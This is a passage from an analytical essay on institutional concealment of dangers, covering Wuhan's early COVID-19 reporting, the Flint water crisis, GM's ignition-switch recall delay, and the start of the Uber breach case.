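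Better evidence comes from a meeting at Wuhan's health commission on 10 January. A doctor who attended, quoted by Liu under a pseudonym, recalls that the city presented 41 confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected ones. The visiting experts wanted the city to report both. The next day officials announced only the 41. A shortage of tests doesn't explain that decision, because the officials already had the larger number. This is one anonymous witness's recollection, though, and a cautious official could argue that suspected cases shouldn't be counted as cases.

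### A definition that confirmed itself

The experts who visited Wuhan in early January reported no clear evidence that the virus spread between people, partly because patients counted as cases only if they had had contact with the Huanan seafood market. Investigators adopted this rule because most of the first patients had some link to the market and SARS had come from animals.

Under the rule, hospitals mostly did not test, or did not count, people with the same symptoms who had never been near the market. As a result, most of the 41 confirmed cases had a link to the market, which made an animal source look more likely and spread between people less likely. The definition excluded three of Zhang Jixian's first seven patients, who were members of one family with no exposure to the market. On 30 December a joint team from the province and the city had noted a family with several infected members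 but concluded that there were no clusters. Good Authority, a political science website, argues that China CDC's experts would probably have recognised the contagion sooner if they had seen the team's report.

The other criteria were just as narrow. Officials confirmed a case only if the patient tested positive and a laboratory in Beijing had sequenced the sample. The visiting teams looked for severe pneumonia, which excluded people with milder symptoms.

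Peaple's interview with Yang contains an unflattering but fairly innocent explanation for the narrow case definition. It was influenza season, and some leading experts feared that a broader definition would leave them with too many people to test. Yang considers the decision tragic because China had enough laboratory capacity while the number of cases was small. The experts' fear is enough to explain why they adopted the narrow definition, though it may also have suited officials who wanted a low count. That fear explains less well why the definition remained in place after officials closed the market on 1 January. New patients should have stopped appearing once the incubation period had passed, but they kept appearing, and some doctors tried to report them as evidence of contagion.

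### Beijing's six days

On 13 January 2020 Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. In 2003 Ma had vouched for Beijing's count of 22 SARS cases. According to a memo of the teleconference, he called the new outbreak "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003", clusters of cases suggested spread between people, and every locality was told to prepare for a pandemic.

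China CDC moved to its highest level of emergency response on 15 January 2020. This was close to a formal declaration, but officials did not announce it. The National Health Commission also sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions for finding and isolating patients, marked "not to be publicly disclosed". That same day Li Qun, the head of China CDC's emergency centre, told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low.

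On 20 January the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan announced on television that the virus did pass from person to person, and President Xi Jinping made his first public comments on the outbreak. Three days later the government closed off Wuhan. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer report, more than 3,000 people were infected during the week of public silence.

The evidence for these six days is strong. The memo came from an anonymous source, but two other people familiar with the teleconference confirmed its contents, and the government published a shortened account of the meeting in February. Honest uncertainty doesn't explain why officials were considerably more worried in private than in public. Li Qun's statement might have been sincere, since planners often prepare for things they think unlikely, but the instruction to keep the plan from the public shows that officials withheld information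 on purpose.

The leaders' reason for waiting is less certain and does not appear in the documents. Ma stressed social stability and the national political meetings coming up in March, and Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, guessed that leaders "wanted to let it play out a little more". The commission maintains that it published information in an open and timely way. Ray Yip, a former head of the US CDC's office in China, thought six days "not an unreasonable delay", given how much officials were doing behind the scenes. The Hong Kong epidemiologist Benjamin Cowling pointed out that health officials who raise a false alarm lose credibility.

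One weakness in Yip's defence is that some of the measures could not work in secret. After the teleconference, Beijing told Hubei to cut down on large gatherings. On 18 January a Wuhan neighbourhood held a banquet for more than 40,000 families. Local officials should have cancelled it, but they would have had to explain why, and the families had no reason to stay at home.

### Who was holding back the news?

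Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state media in late January that he "could disclose information only after being authorized". The law partly supported him, because announcing an epidemic was still the National Health Commission's job. But Wuhan's health commission was issuing public statements throughout the period. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The Lessons and Experiences That Can Be Learned From China*, count 16 briefings by 20 January. In the five before 11 January, the commission stated that no medical worker had caught the disease and that there was no evidence of spread between people. A lack of authority might explain the mayor's silence, but it doesn't explain these reassurances or why hospital cases were missing from the direct reporting system, which hospitals could use without authorisation.

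Beijing's experts blamed the city, and one told the magazine *Caijing* anonymously that local hospitals and health officials had refused to cooperate fully. When visiting experts asked for truthful reports, a local health leader replied, "Do you suspect that I am concealing the report?" The leader of the second team, Wang Guangfa, wrote in March that he had always suspected that the virus could spread between people. By then he had reason to say so, and his team had found no clear signs of contagion in January. A later China CDC study established that more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had fallen ill during its visit.

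The best evidence against blaming only Wuhan's officials comes from Shenzhen, which is hundreds of miles away and was outside their control. On 12 January a team there led by the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed that six members of one family had the virus. Yuen said he informed disease control centres at every level, including Beijing, but the national count did not change, and Shenzhen did not record its first case until 19 January. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had generally failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them, but Yuen's account suggests that at least some of the failure was in Beijing.

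Newer evidence also places some responsibility on higher-level officials. ABC News' *Toxic*, a later Associated Press investigation, found that as early as 6 January 2020, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus and barred researchers from working with him. So Beijing was controlling information about the virus a week before the Thai case. These restrictions applied to research, however, and don't show what national leaders knew about the number of patients.

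*Analysis of China's fight against COVID-19 from the perspective of policy tools* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) defends everyone involved, arguing that the disease was new and that existing medical technology could not establish spread between people before 20 January. This is partly right, because a family can fall ill together from a shared source, so a few such families wouldn't prove that the virus spread between people. But sick doctors and nurses are much harder to explain by a shared source, and recognising them takes no special technology. Yang describes a major Wuhan hospital that ran its own tests in early January, against the central regulations, concluded that the virus was contagious and tried to tell the authorities.

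Experts in Beijing really were uncertain, but officials had created much of that uncertainty. For the first days of January, it would be unfair to accuse national leaders of hiding information they did not yet have. After 14 January, uncertainty explains little of the silence.

### Promotion and blame

Yang explains the earlier weeks more by the system in which officials worked than by any one decision. Ran's review, *Wuhan*, summarises the book as arguing that political structure, bureaucratic process and cognitive biases all hindered the flow of information. Cheng's (2026) review, also titled *Wuhan*, highlights the book's account of an "organizational climate of silence", in which performance evaluations penalised officials for bad events on their watch. Cheng's main reservation, that Yang neglects the experience of ordinary citizens, doesn't affect the argument about officials.

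Chinese officials owe their jobs to their superiors, not to voters. A city health director who hears of seven odd cases of pneumonia a week before a political congress therefore has reason to keep quiet. If he reports the cases and they come to nothing, he has spoiled the congress and looks foolish. If they turn into an epidemic, it goes on his record even though he reported them. If he says nothing and the cases come to nothing, nobody finds out. Silence leaves him clearly worse off only if an epidemic follows, and most small clusters of pneumonia don't become epidemics. Laxminarayan and Malani's model leaves out this conflict between the official's interests and the country's because it treats a country as a single decision-maker.

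Harsher punishment should in theory deter officials from hiding outbreaks, but it can encourage hiding when officials are punished for the outbreak itself. In 2003 the government disciplined nearly 1,000 officials for their handling of SARS. It also made local officials sign pledges that held them personally responsible for cases in their area, whatever the state of their hospitals, which gave them another reason to hide cases. Reported cases fell soon after superiors demanded fewer, and the Institute of Medicine chapter reports that officials kept manipulating SARS figures after the April crackdown.

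Superiors want to know about a real epidemic, but they also benefit from having someone below them to blame if it goes badly. On 19 January 2020, the day before the public admission, Wuhan's authorities announced that they had done a good job under the leadership of the National Health Commission. The commission replied that it too had done well, but that the main responsibility was local. Yang reads this exchange as each side preparing to blame the other.

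Beijing was in a better position to get its account accepted. By 21 February, 620 officials in Wuhan had been punished, and the party had replaced senior leaders in the city and the province. An article in China Leadership Monitor notes that Beijing punished only local officials, apparently to deflect blame from the top. A national minister had lost his job in 2003, but Ma kept his, so accountability had weakened in this respect.

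Subordinates who expect to take the blame have good reason to wait for instructions, as local leaders did at Pripyat in 1986. Xi later complained that officials at every level always needed him to decide, but Yang observes that the party under Xi had introduced rules requiring local authorities to refer major cases to higher authorities.

The evidence that officials hide bad news is stronger than the evidence that their superiors benefit from not hearing it. Superiors did blame others once the outbreak was public, but there is no evidence that they had stayed ignorant on purpose. The government had built a network that let Beijing see every hospital's cases, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to be able to deny knowledge.

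### Was the second delay shorter?

*Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) counts the days from the first known case to each official step. The table adds the dates when officials admitted how many SARS cases Beijing had and that COVID-19 was spreading between people.

| Step | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill | 16 November 2002 | 8 December 2019 |
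| First public notice | 10 February 2003 (day 86) | 31 December 2019 (day 23) |
| Notice to WHO | 11 February 2003 (day 87) | 3 January 2020 (day 26) |
| National duty to report cases | 8 April 2003 (day 143) | 20 January 2020 (day 43) |
| Frank public admission | 20 April 2003 (day 155) | 20 January 2020 (day 43) |

Some of these researchers belong to a laboratory of the National Health Commission, which had an interest in the result, but their dates are easy to check. In every row of the table, China was at least three times as fast in 2020 as in 2003.

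The direct reporting system probably does not deserve the credit. It was supposed to work even when local officials were reluctant to report, but it did not help with the first cases. The first public notice came one day after a leak, and the first case in Thailand prompted the national response. Doctors who remembered SARS recognised the symptoms, and laboratories that could sequence a virus within days confirmed their suspicions. The reform may have helped in less visible ways, since China CDC at least had plans and trained staff to send.

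The new virus also spread much faster, so a shorter delay could do more harm. Shangguan and colleagues note that SARS took six months to reach 24 of China's 34 provinces and regions, while COVID-19 reached all 34 in 54 days.

### What would an earlier start have prevented?

The best-known estimate comes from *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai et al., 2020), which simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities up to 29 February 2020. In each city, the model moved people from susceptible to exposed, then infectious, then recovered or isolated. Mobile phone data determined how many people travelled between cities and how far contacts fell once restrictions began. Lai and colleagues then reran the model with all of China's measures starting earlier.

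| Measures start earlier by | Reduction in cases in mainland China |
|---|---|
| One week | 66% |
| Two weeks | 86% |
| Three weeks | 95% |

All three percentages follow from roughly the same growth rate, with cases multiplying by about 2.7 each week, or doubling about every five days. At that rate, acting one week earlier would have left about 37% of the cases, two weeks earlier 14%, and three weeks earlier 5%. If the virus was spreading faster than that, each week would have prevented an even larger share of cases.

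The model assumes that the disease spread as it did among early patients in Wuhan and that people normally travelled as they did in phone data several years old. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, which appraised the study, pointed out that people in the model infect nobody else once doctors have detected them. This probably exaggerates the benefit of finding cases. The model's total of about 114,000 cases implies that China detected more than half of all infections, so the real epidemic may have been considerably larger.

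A more important assumption for judging officials is that the whole package of measures, including travel bans, mass isolation and the closing of public places, starts early and works just as well. On 2 January, three weeks before Wuhan was closed, the city had announced 27 cases and had no routine test. No government would have shut down a city of 11 million people on that evidence, and Yang agrees that nobody could have expected it. The 95% therefore doesn't measure the harm caused by the officials' silence.

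Two weeks earlier would have been 9 January, the day before Wuhan's officials discussed their suspected cases at a meeting. A strong response was conceivable then if the hospitals' reports had reached Beijing, but it would probably have been weaker than the later one.

One week earlier means 16 January, two days after the teleconference. By then national leaders had the information and had begun to act on it, so the 66% is the most relevant of the three figures. It is still likely to be too high an estimate for the six days of silence, because Beijing had already started some measures in private and a public warning is not the same as a lockdown. Nobody has modelled the effect of a warning alone, but Yang thinks it would have done a great deal because people in China remembered SARS and would have put on masks at the mere mention of a similar virus.

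## Why did Flint's water become an official emergency only after twenty months?

Like Wuhan's officials, the people running Flint, Michigan, answered to their superiors and not to voters when lead began to contaminate the city's drinking water. The state's governor, Rick Snyder, had declared a financial emergency in Flint in November 2011 and appointed an emergency manager to run the city in place of its elected leaders. That financial emergency was still in effect when the water became contaminated, but nobody declared a state of emergency over the water until 14 December 2015, almost 20 months after the city began drawing it from the Flint River.

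### How lead got into the water

For decades Flint had bought its water from Detroit, which added a chemical that coats the inside of pipes to slow corrosion. The city planned to join a new pipeline from Lake Huron in 2016. To save money until then, the emergency manager switched the city to river water on 25 April 2014. The river water was highly corrosive and Flint did not treat it to prevent corrosion, so lead from the pipes leached into the water of nearly 100,000 people. Lead can lower children's intelligence and disturb their behaviour, and no level of it in drinking water is safe.

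The federal Lead and Copper Rule requires a water system of Flint's size to control corrosion unless tests over two consecutive six-month periods find no more than 5 parts per billion of lead at the tap. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), which enforced the rule, told Flint to run the tests first and decide about treatment afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which supervises the states, later told MDEQ that a city changing its water source had to maintain corrosion treatment without a break. The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded in *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018) that MDEQ's staff had misinterpreted the law.

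Eight days before the switch, Michael Glasgow, who worked at the treatment plant, told MDEQ that distributing the water so soon would be "against my direction". Many other warnings followed, and those below come mainly from the Inspector General's timeline and from state emails that Bridge Magazine collected.

| Date | Warning | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | General Motors stops using the water at its engine plant because it may corrode parts | An MDEQ engineer stresses that nobody should brand the water "corrosive" from a public health standpoint |
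| January 2015 | The first round of official tests gives a result of 6 ppb | MDEQ waits for a second round |
| February 2015 | One family's tap water contains 104 ppb of lead | An MDEQ supervisor wonders why EPA sees "this one sample as such a big deal" |
| June 2015 | Miguel Del Toral, an EPA scientist, reports high lead levels and the lack of corrosion control | The mayor assures residents on 9 July that the water is safe |
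| Early September 2015 | Researchers from Virginia Tech report elevated lead in 40% of homes | EPA's regional head urges the state and the mayor to act |
| 24 September 2015 | Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, reports that the share of children with elevated blood lead has nearly doubled | The city issues a lead advisory the next day, and the state confirms the findings on 1 October |

MDEQ could cite official results that looked acceptable. A city has to take further action when more than 10% of its samples exceed 15 ppb, and Flint's second round, at 11 ppb, was under that limit. But the city had no accurate record of which homes had lead pipes, so it couldn't focus its sampling on them. It also told residents to run their taps the night before taking a sample, which flushes out some of the lead. Del Toral warned EPA colleagues about this in February 2015. As with Wuhan's narrow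 case definition, the method that reassured officials was likely to understate the problem.

### The declarations

Twenty months overstates the delay because it counts from April 2014, when nobody knew about lead in the water. It also runs slightly past the first declaration. Genesee County, which includes Flint, declared a public health emergency within days of the city's advisory of 25 September 2015 and advised residents against drinking unfiltered water, according to a court brief by Concerned Pastors for Social Action (2016) and other plaintiffs. Flint switched back to Detroit's water on 16 October.

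Broader emergency declarations came much later, from Flint's mayor on 14 December 2015, the county on 4 January 2016, the governor on 5 January and President Barack Obama on 16 January. On 21 January, the EPA issued an emergency order to the city and the state. Officials had acknowledged the problem and taken the most important protective action more than three months before that order. But the damaged pipes kept releasing lead, and levels did not fall below the federal limit until late 2016, so residents still needed another source of water. Donors had paid for 5,000 filters in October 2015. The January declarations brought $5 million in federal aid and the National Guard to help distribute bottled water.

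Snyder had appointed a task force of five outsiders in October to investigate. Davis, Kolb and colleagues (2016) write in *Final Report* that the task force recommended an emergency declaration to his office as early as November. They attribute the delay to officials' reluctance to "elevate concerns", disagreement about the appropriate level of emergency, and long application forms. Ken Sikkema, one of the five, called the procedures "pretty Byzantine and complicated" (Connecticut Public, 2016). The task force thought the procedures needed to be clearer for man-made disasters.

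Confusing paperwork probably explains part of those three months. It may also have mattered that Karen Weaver, the mayor who was first to declare an emergency, had defeated the incumbent only in November. Unlike her predecessor, she had not told residents that the water was safe, so she had no assurance to retract.

### Could EPA have acted in June?

Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act lets EPA issue an emergency order when contamination may pose an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health and state and local authorities have failed to protect people. By June 2015, EPA's regional office knew that Flint had no corrosion control, that at least four homes had lead above 15 ppb, and that neither the city nor the state had told residents of the risk. In *Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan, Demonstrates a Need to Clarify EPA Authority* (2016), the Inspector General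 concluded that this was enough for an order. EPA did not issue one until 211 days after Del Toral's report.

EPA's regional office held back because it mistakenly believed that the agency could not legally intervene while the state was taking action. EPA's 1991 guidance allowed it to step in if the state's measures were too weak or too slow. From September, enforcement staff at headquarters recommended an order but left the decision to the region, which EPA's head overruled in January.

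The region's mistake may well have been sincere. EPA rarely issued such orders to cities in states that ran their own drinking water programmes, and the guidance gave no examples of an inadequate state response. There was also some technical doubt. When a regional staff member asked in May about starting corrosion treatment immediately, an EPA research expert advised making it part of a long-term plan.

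Four homes is also a small number in a city of Flint's size, and the Inspector General's judgement relied partly on hindsight. But EPA did not have to prove that lead was everywhere before ordering alternative water for the affected homes and a study of how far the contamination extended. Both would have been sensible precautions even if the problem had turned out to be small.

### Who was responsible for the water?

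Several public bodies clearly had power over Flint's water, whereas in Lombardy politicians disputed who had the power to close two towns. Each body in Flint could leave the problem to another. City staff followed MDEQ's advice. Liane Shekter-Smith, who ran MDEQ's drinking water office, wrote in January 2015 that when Flint chose the river, "our role wasn't to tell them our opinion". The governor's office and the state health department relied on MDEQ's assurances, and EPA deferred to MDEQ as the state regulator.

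EPA's regional office received 87 complaints about Flint's water before the emergency order, 30 of them mentioning lead. It typically replied with form letters telling people to contact MDEQ or the city. In 11 cases, the EPA Office of Inspector General found no record of any reply. Some residents had written to the White House, which forwarded their emails to the same regional office.

EPA had also agreed to let MDEQ save money by no longer enforcing certain requirements. By 2015 the agreement covered 11 of them, including penalties for cities that failed to submit forms describing where they had sampled for lead. A contractor had told EPA in 2010 that MDEQ should reconsider. These cuts made it harder to notice that Flint was testing the wrong homes, though no one made them to hide lead there.

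Snyder described the crisis as a failure of local, state and federal government, an example of what Hood calls an agency strategy for spreading blame. According to Bridge Magazine, the task force rejected this description because it implied that all three were equally at fault, and assigned primary responsibility to MDEQ. The task force could not compel testimony, but its conclusion is more credible because it contradicted the governor who had appointed it.

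### Attacking the critics

MDEQ's staff put more effort into resisting the people who raised doubts than into checking whether they were right. In April 2015, after Del Toral objected to the lack of corrosion control, one supervisor suggested that MDEQ's director might have to call EPA about Del Toral's "over-reaches". A colleague agreed that the second-guessing was "getting tiresome". In a December 2015 letter quoted in Resilience's *Michigan DEQ's Responsibility to Ensure Public Safety Collapsed in Flint*, the task force wrote that MDEQ had seemed "more determined to discredit the work of others" than to do its own job.

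The state health department had blood test results that could have shown much earlier whether children were absorbing more lead. Davis and colleagues found that the department was slow to analyse them and reluctant to share them with Hanna-Attisha and with Marc Edwards, who led the Virginia Tech research. Brush (2016) quotes Edwards as saying that the department's scientists asked MDEQ about the water and "were fed MDEQ talking points". Edwards was not a neutral observer by then, but the task force also found that the department had relied too heavily on MDEQ.

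### The Legionnaires' outbreak

Flint's water may also have caused an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch by inhaling droplets of contaminated water. The county health department raised the possible link to the water in October 2014. That month, a state health official wrote that Shekter-Smith was worried about an imminent announcement naming the water as the source. The official had told her that the link was still a hypothesis.

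By February 2015 the county was consulting outside experts about 47 cases. In March Jim Henry, a county health official, pointed out that the cases matched the timing of the switch to river water. An MDEQ supervisor called any conclusion about the public water system "premature". WSWS (2016), a socialist news site, reports that MDEQ's spokesman told one of Snyder's advisers that Henry was "beyond irresponsible". Later that month, an EPA manager told colleagues that the state was working out how to inform the public.

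Snyder announced the outbreak on 13 January 2016, 15 months after the county first raised its concern. About 90 people had fallen ill, and at least 12 of them had died.

Officials could have warned doctors and residents about an unusual number of cases without saying where the bacteria came from, so doubt about the source doesn't explain their silence. The doubt itself was reasonable, since even in March 2016 the task force called the definitive cause uncertain. The evidence of a motive is better here than for lead, because at least one senior official was apparently worried about the announcement itself. However, that evidence is a single email, which records her concern second-hand.

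### Cost, blame or a misread rule?

Cost largely explains why Flint stayed on the river. When senior Snyder aides suggested returning to Detroit's water in October 2014, his office disregarded them because of the expense and MDEQ's assurances. In January 2015 Detroit offered to waive a $4 million reconnection fee, according to Bridge Magazine, but Flint declined. In April the state attached conditions to an emergency loan that effectively prevented the city from going back without the state's approval. By September 2017 federal and state governments had spent more than $400 million on the crisis, over 100 times the reconnection fee, although the fee was only part of what Detroit's water would have cost.

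It is less clear why MDEQ did not require corrosion treatment. The best evidence for a sincere misreading is in the department's emails, where staff mostly sounded complacent or annoyed, and no more worried than they did in public. In January 2015 Shekter-Smith suggested privately that corrosive water was stripping material from the pipes, but she was explaining the water's colour and did not mention lead.

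A misreading can't account for everything, however. The first test result, 6 ppb, was above the 5 ppb limit, so even on MDEQ's interpretation Flint could no longer qualify for an exemption in that year of testing. In February 2015 an MDEQ manager told EPA that Flint had an "optimized" corrosion control programme, although another employee had confirmed the previous June that the plant would not be adding a corrosion inhibitor. MDEQ corrected the manager's claim only in April. On 1 May it told EPA that a corrosion study would be "of little to no value", since the city would change its water source again in about a year. By then the staff seem to have hoped the problem would end when the pipeline opened.

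Flint Water Study (2015), the Virginia Tech team's website, argued that the original mistake had given MDEQ "a vested interest in covering up the problem". This describes the incentive fairly, but none of the emails shows anyone deciding to hide lead they knew was harming people. More probably, an honest mistake in 2014 became harder to admit each time MDEQ defended it. On 18 October 2015, two days after Flint stopped using the river, the department conceded that it had misread the rule.

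### Race and local democracy

Davis and colleagues called Flint "a clear case of environmental injustice". The Michigan Civil Rights Commission went further in its *Flint Water Crisis Report*, concluding that race had been a factor, though it did not accuse the decision-makers of racism or of deliberately treating Flint differently. It argued that decades of segregated housing and schooling had left a mostly non-white city poor and without political influence, so officials could ignore its complaints. The commission did not think the crisis would have been allowed to happen in Ann Arbor, a much wealthier Michigan city. That seems likely, but nobody can test it, and the commission based its finding on the history of segregation rather than on any particular decision about the water. The commission also admitted that it had failed to respond when residents called for help.

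The evidence about local democracy is more direct. In March 2015 Flint's elected council voted to do "all things necessary" to stop using the river, but the emergency manager refused, insisting the water was safe. Michigan's voters had struck down the emergency manager law in a 2012 referendum, but Snyder and Republican legislators soon replaced it, as SBAM, a business association, recounts. An elected government might still have chosen the river to save money, and Flint's mayor was also telling people the water was safe, but the council tried to end the exposure seven months before the state did.

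In January 2015, while Flint's water exceeded the limit for a disinfection by-product, the state gave bottled water to its own employees in the city. This concerned Shekter-Smith's office, because the official notice had not told residents to stop drinking tap water.

### What happened afterwards

Prosecutors charged 15 state and local officials in 2016 and 2017. They accused six of them, all state workers, of withholding or altering data on children's blood lead, or of failing to act on the danger. Seven of the 15 pleaded no contest to misdemeanours. A new attorney general's office dropped the remaining cases in 2019, started again, and in 2021 charged nine people, including Snyder. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the judge who issued the indictments had no power to do so, and the last of the cases ended in 2023 without any criminal trial having examined why officials had waited.

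In November 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $626 million for residents, of which the state paid $600 million. Most of the money was for people who had been children during the crisis.

*EPA ends emergency order for Flint's water* (Willson, 2025) reports that by May 2025 Flint had replaced more than 97% of its lead pipes and its water met federal standards. On 19 May, the EPA announced that it was lifting the emergency order, more than nine years after issuing it (EPA, 2025).

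## Why do companies conceal safety failures and breaches they know about?

General Motors (GM) stopped using Flint's river water at its engine plant in October 2014, about a year before the state admitted that the water was harming children. GM had been far slower to act on a faulty ignition switch in its own cars. It began recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and similar models in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers learned of the fault.

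Companies keep quiet for many of the same reasons as governments, but also for reasons of their own. Bad news can lower a company's share price within hours, and senior managers usually receive part of their pay in shares, so an announcement can cost them money personally. Lawsuits also threaten companies more than governments. In the United States, people who sue a company can demand its internal documents through a process called discovery. A jury that sees proof that managers ignored a known danger can award punitive damages on top of compensation, whereas most American public bodies are immune from such damages. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to worry about what engineers write down, and a danger is easy to ignore if nobody records it.

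When a company discloses a danger late, its staff may not have known about it, may have suspected it and avoided finding out, or may have known and hidden it. All three happened at GM, at different times and sometimes in different offices.

### A decade of meetings at General Motors

The Cobalt's ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and cut the power steering and power brakes. Turning the switch also disabled the airbags, so a driver who lost control might crash without a working airbag.

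In March 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. He told the Senate that a single engineer had approved the switch although it was far below GM's specification (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). Other engineers knew from the start that Cobalts were stalling but did not consider this a safety problem. Those who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail too, so they debated whether a repair was worth the money.

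In November 2004, GM engineers took possible solutions for the faulty ignition switch to two committees, but no fix resulted, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Witnesses called this sort of behaviour the "GM nod", when everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing about it, or the "GM salute", when people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show who was responsible.

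In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. This misled GM's investigators for years, because cars from the 2008 model year onwards had a much better accident record even though they appeared to have the same switch. Valukas found that the engineer later told safety staff he had never changed it. The engineer has denied lying.

| Period | What GM's staff knew | How to describe it |
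|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2006 | The switch slipped and cars stalled, but investigators did not connect this with the airbags | Not knowing the worst of it |
| 2007 to early 2012 | Airbags were failing in fatal crashes, and by 2011 the switch was a suspect | Not wanting to know, or not trying hard enough to find out |
| Spring 2012 to February 2014 | The switch was a safety defect that could disable the airbags | Hiding |

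The middle period is the hardest to judge. People outside GM connected the switch with the airbags as early as 2007, partly from information that GM also had. In 2011 GM's outside lawyers warned that juries might award punitive damages because the company had failed to act for so long. GM's investigation still made little progress until 2013, when an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and saw that they were different. An investigator who wanted an answer could have done this years earlier. But GM had many slow, badly organised people, and they would have left much the same record as people who were afraid of the answer.

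In a 2015 agreement with prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to tell the regulator and the public about the defect from the spring of 2012 until about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, a government summary. The law gave it five working days to report the defect. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that during that time GM's recall committee waited for months, partly because nobody had immediately told it about the deaths.

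### Words to avoid

GM discouraged its staff from describing dangers plainly. In 2005, it drafted a service bulletin warning that its cars could "stall", but left the word out of the version it sent to dealers and the regulator, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). Staff considered "stall" a "hot" word that might attract the regulator's attention. Some also took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

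The best evidence of this policy is a set of GM training slides from January 2008, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration attached to its settlement with the company, the *Consent Order* (2014). The slides list dozens of "judgment words" to avoid, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus". Engineers were to write that something "does not perform to design" instead of calling it a defect.

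Some of this was good advice. "Visible crack 25mm long" is more useful to an engineer than "failed", and the slides also told staff to make sure someone dealt with any risk they identified. But the comments classed as unhelpful included one from an employee whose family now refused to ride in the car, and a safety engineer would surely want to follow that up.

The slides leave little doubt that GM was worried about lawsuits and publicity. In them, GM's trainers told staff to imagine their words in a major newspaper, and quoted a 1999 memo that lawyers had used against DaimlerChrysler at trial. In the memo, a senior safety manager considered whether to carry out a survey that NHTSA wanted on cars that slipped from park into reverse. One risk, the manager wrote, was that the survey might give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". People rarely state in writing that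 they would rather not know, and the trainers presented the memo as an example of what not to write.

The slides help explain why a warning might have been too bland to alarm anyone by the time it reached a committee. But they came after engineers set the switch problem aside in 2004 and 2005, and were for people who designed car interiors, so they can't account for that decision.

### Was it a cover-up?

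Anton Valukas, who investigated GM's delay in recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, concluded that the company had not deliberately covered up the defect. At a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the chairman, Tim Murphy, summed up the finding as incompetence and neglect. Murphy still wanted to know whether GM's lawyers had knowingly withheld information from families who sued, which Valukas's report had not settled.

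Fifteen months later, prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal facts from its regulator. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Valukas described a decade in which most people did not understand the defect, while the prosecutors focused on the last two years, when some people did. But Valukas was not entirely independent, since GM had commissioned his report and he later represented the company in its agreement with the Justice Department.

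The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* accuses Valukas of "damage control". The center, a consumer group, points out that more than 300 safety recalls had been for stalling and that GM had lost a court case over whether it was a safety defect. This is a strong objection, because a few Cobalt engineers might have thought of stalling as an inconvenience, but a court had told the company otherwise. The center's other main complaint, that the report ignored 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled models, is weaker. GM had sent those claims to NHTSA, which did not see the pattern either, and many of the crashes presumably had nothing to do with the switch.

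It is also unclear how senior the people who knew about the defect were. In *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*, GM's general counsel told the Senate that he first learned of it in February 2014, although outside lawyers had been warning his department since 2011. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, defended the department by arguing that a pattern may be clear only in hindsight. That defense is fair to a lawyer who settled a single crash case, but it is much less convincing after 2011, when other lawyers had described the pattern in writing.

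Senior executives benefited from not knowing, because an executive who has never heard of a defect can truthfully deny having hidden it. No evidence shows that they arranged not to be told. GM dismissed 15 people, most of them below top management.

### What GM paid

By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. The larger numbers count claims accepted by a compensation fund GM set up, which used a looser test of whether the ignition switch was to blame.

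GM paid NHTSA $35 million, the legal maximum, for missing the five-day deadline. The law allowed a fine of $7,000 per car, or about $15 billion for the 2.19 million cars recalled, but it capped the total, so GM paid about $16 per car. According to the training slides, two earlier GM recalls to add padding to the roof lining cost about $30 and $73 per car. A manager who considered only NHTSA's penalty could therefore have seen it as a modest addition to the cost of a recall that might never be necessary.

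The criminal case was much more expensive. GM forfeited $900 million, or about $411 per car, and accepted an independent monitor. In return, the Justice Department agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM complied. Prosecutors charged no individual, so the shareholders paid. Many of them had not owned the company when the engineers put off the repair, because GM's 2009 bankruptcy had wiped out the previous shareholders.

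### Uber's payment to its hackers

Who knew what is much clearer at Uber, the ride-hailing company. In 2014 a hacker downloaded Uber drivers' data using a login key that an employee had left in publicly visible code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, opened an investigation into Uber's security. Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked on computer crime, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015 and testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

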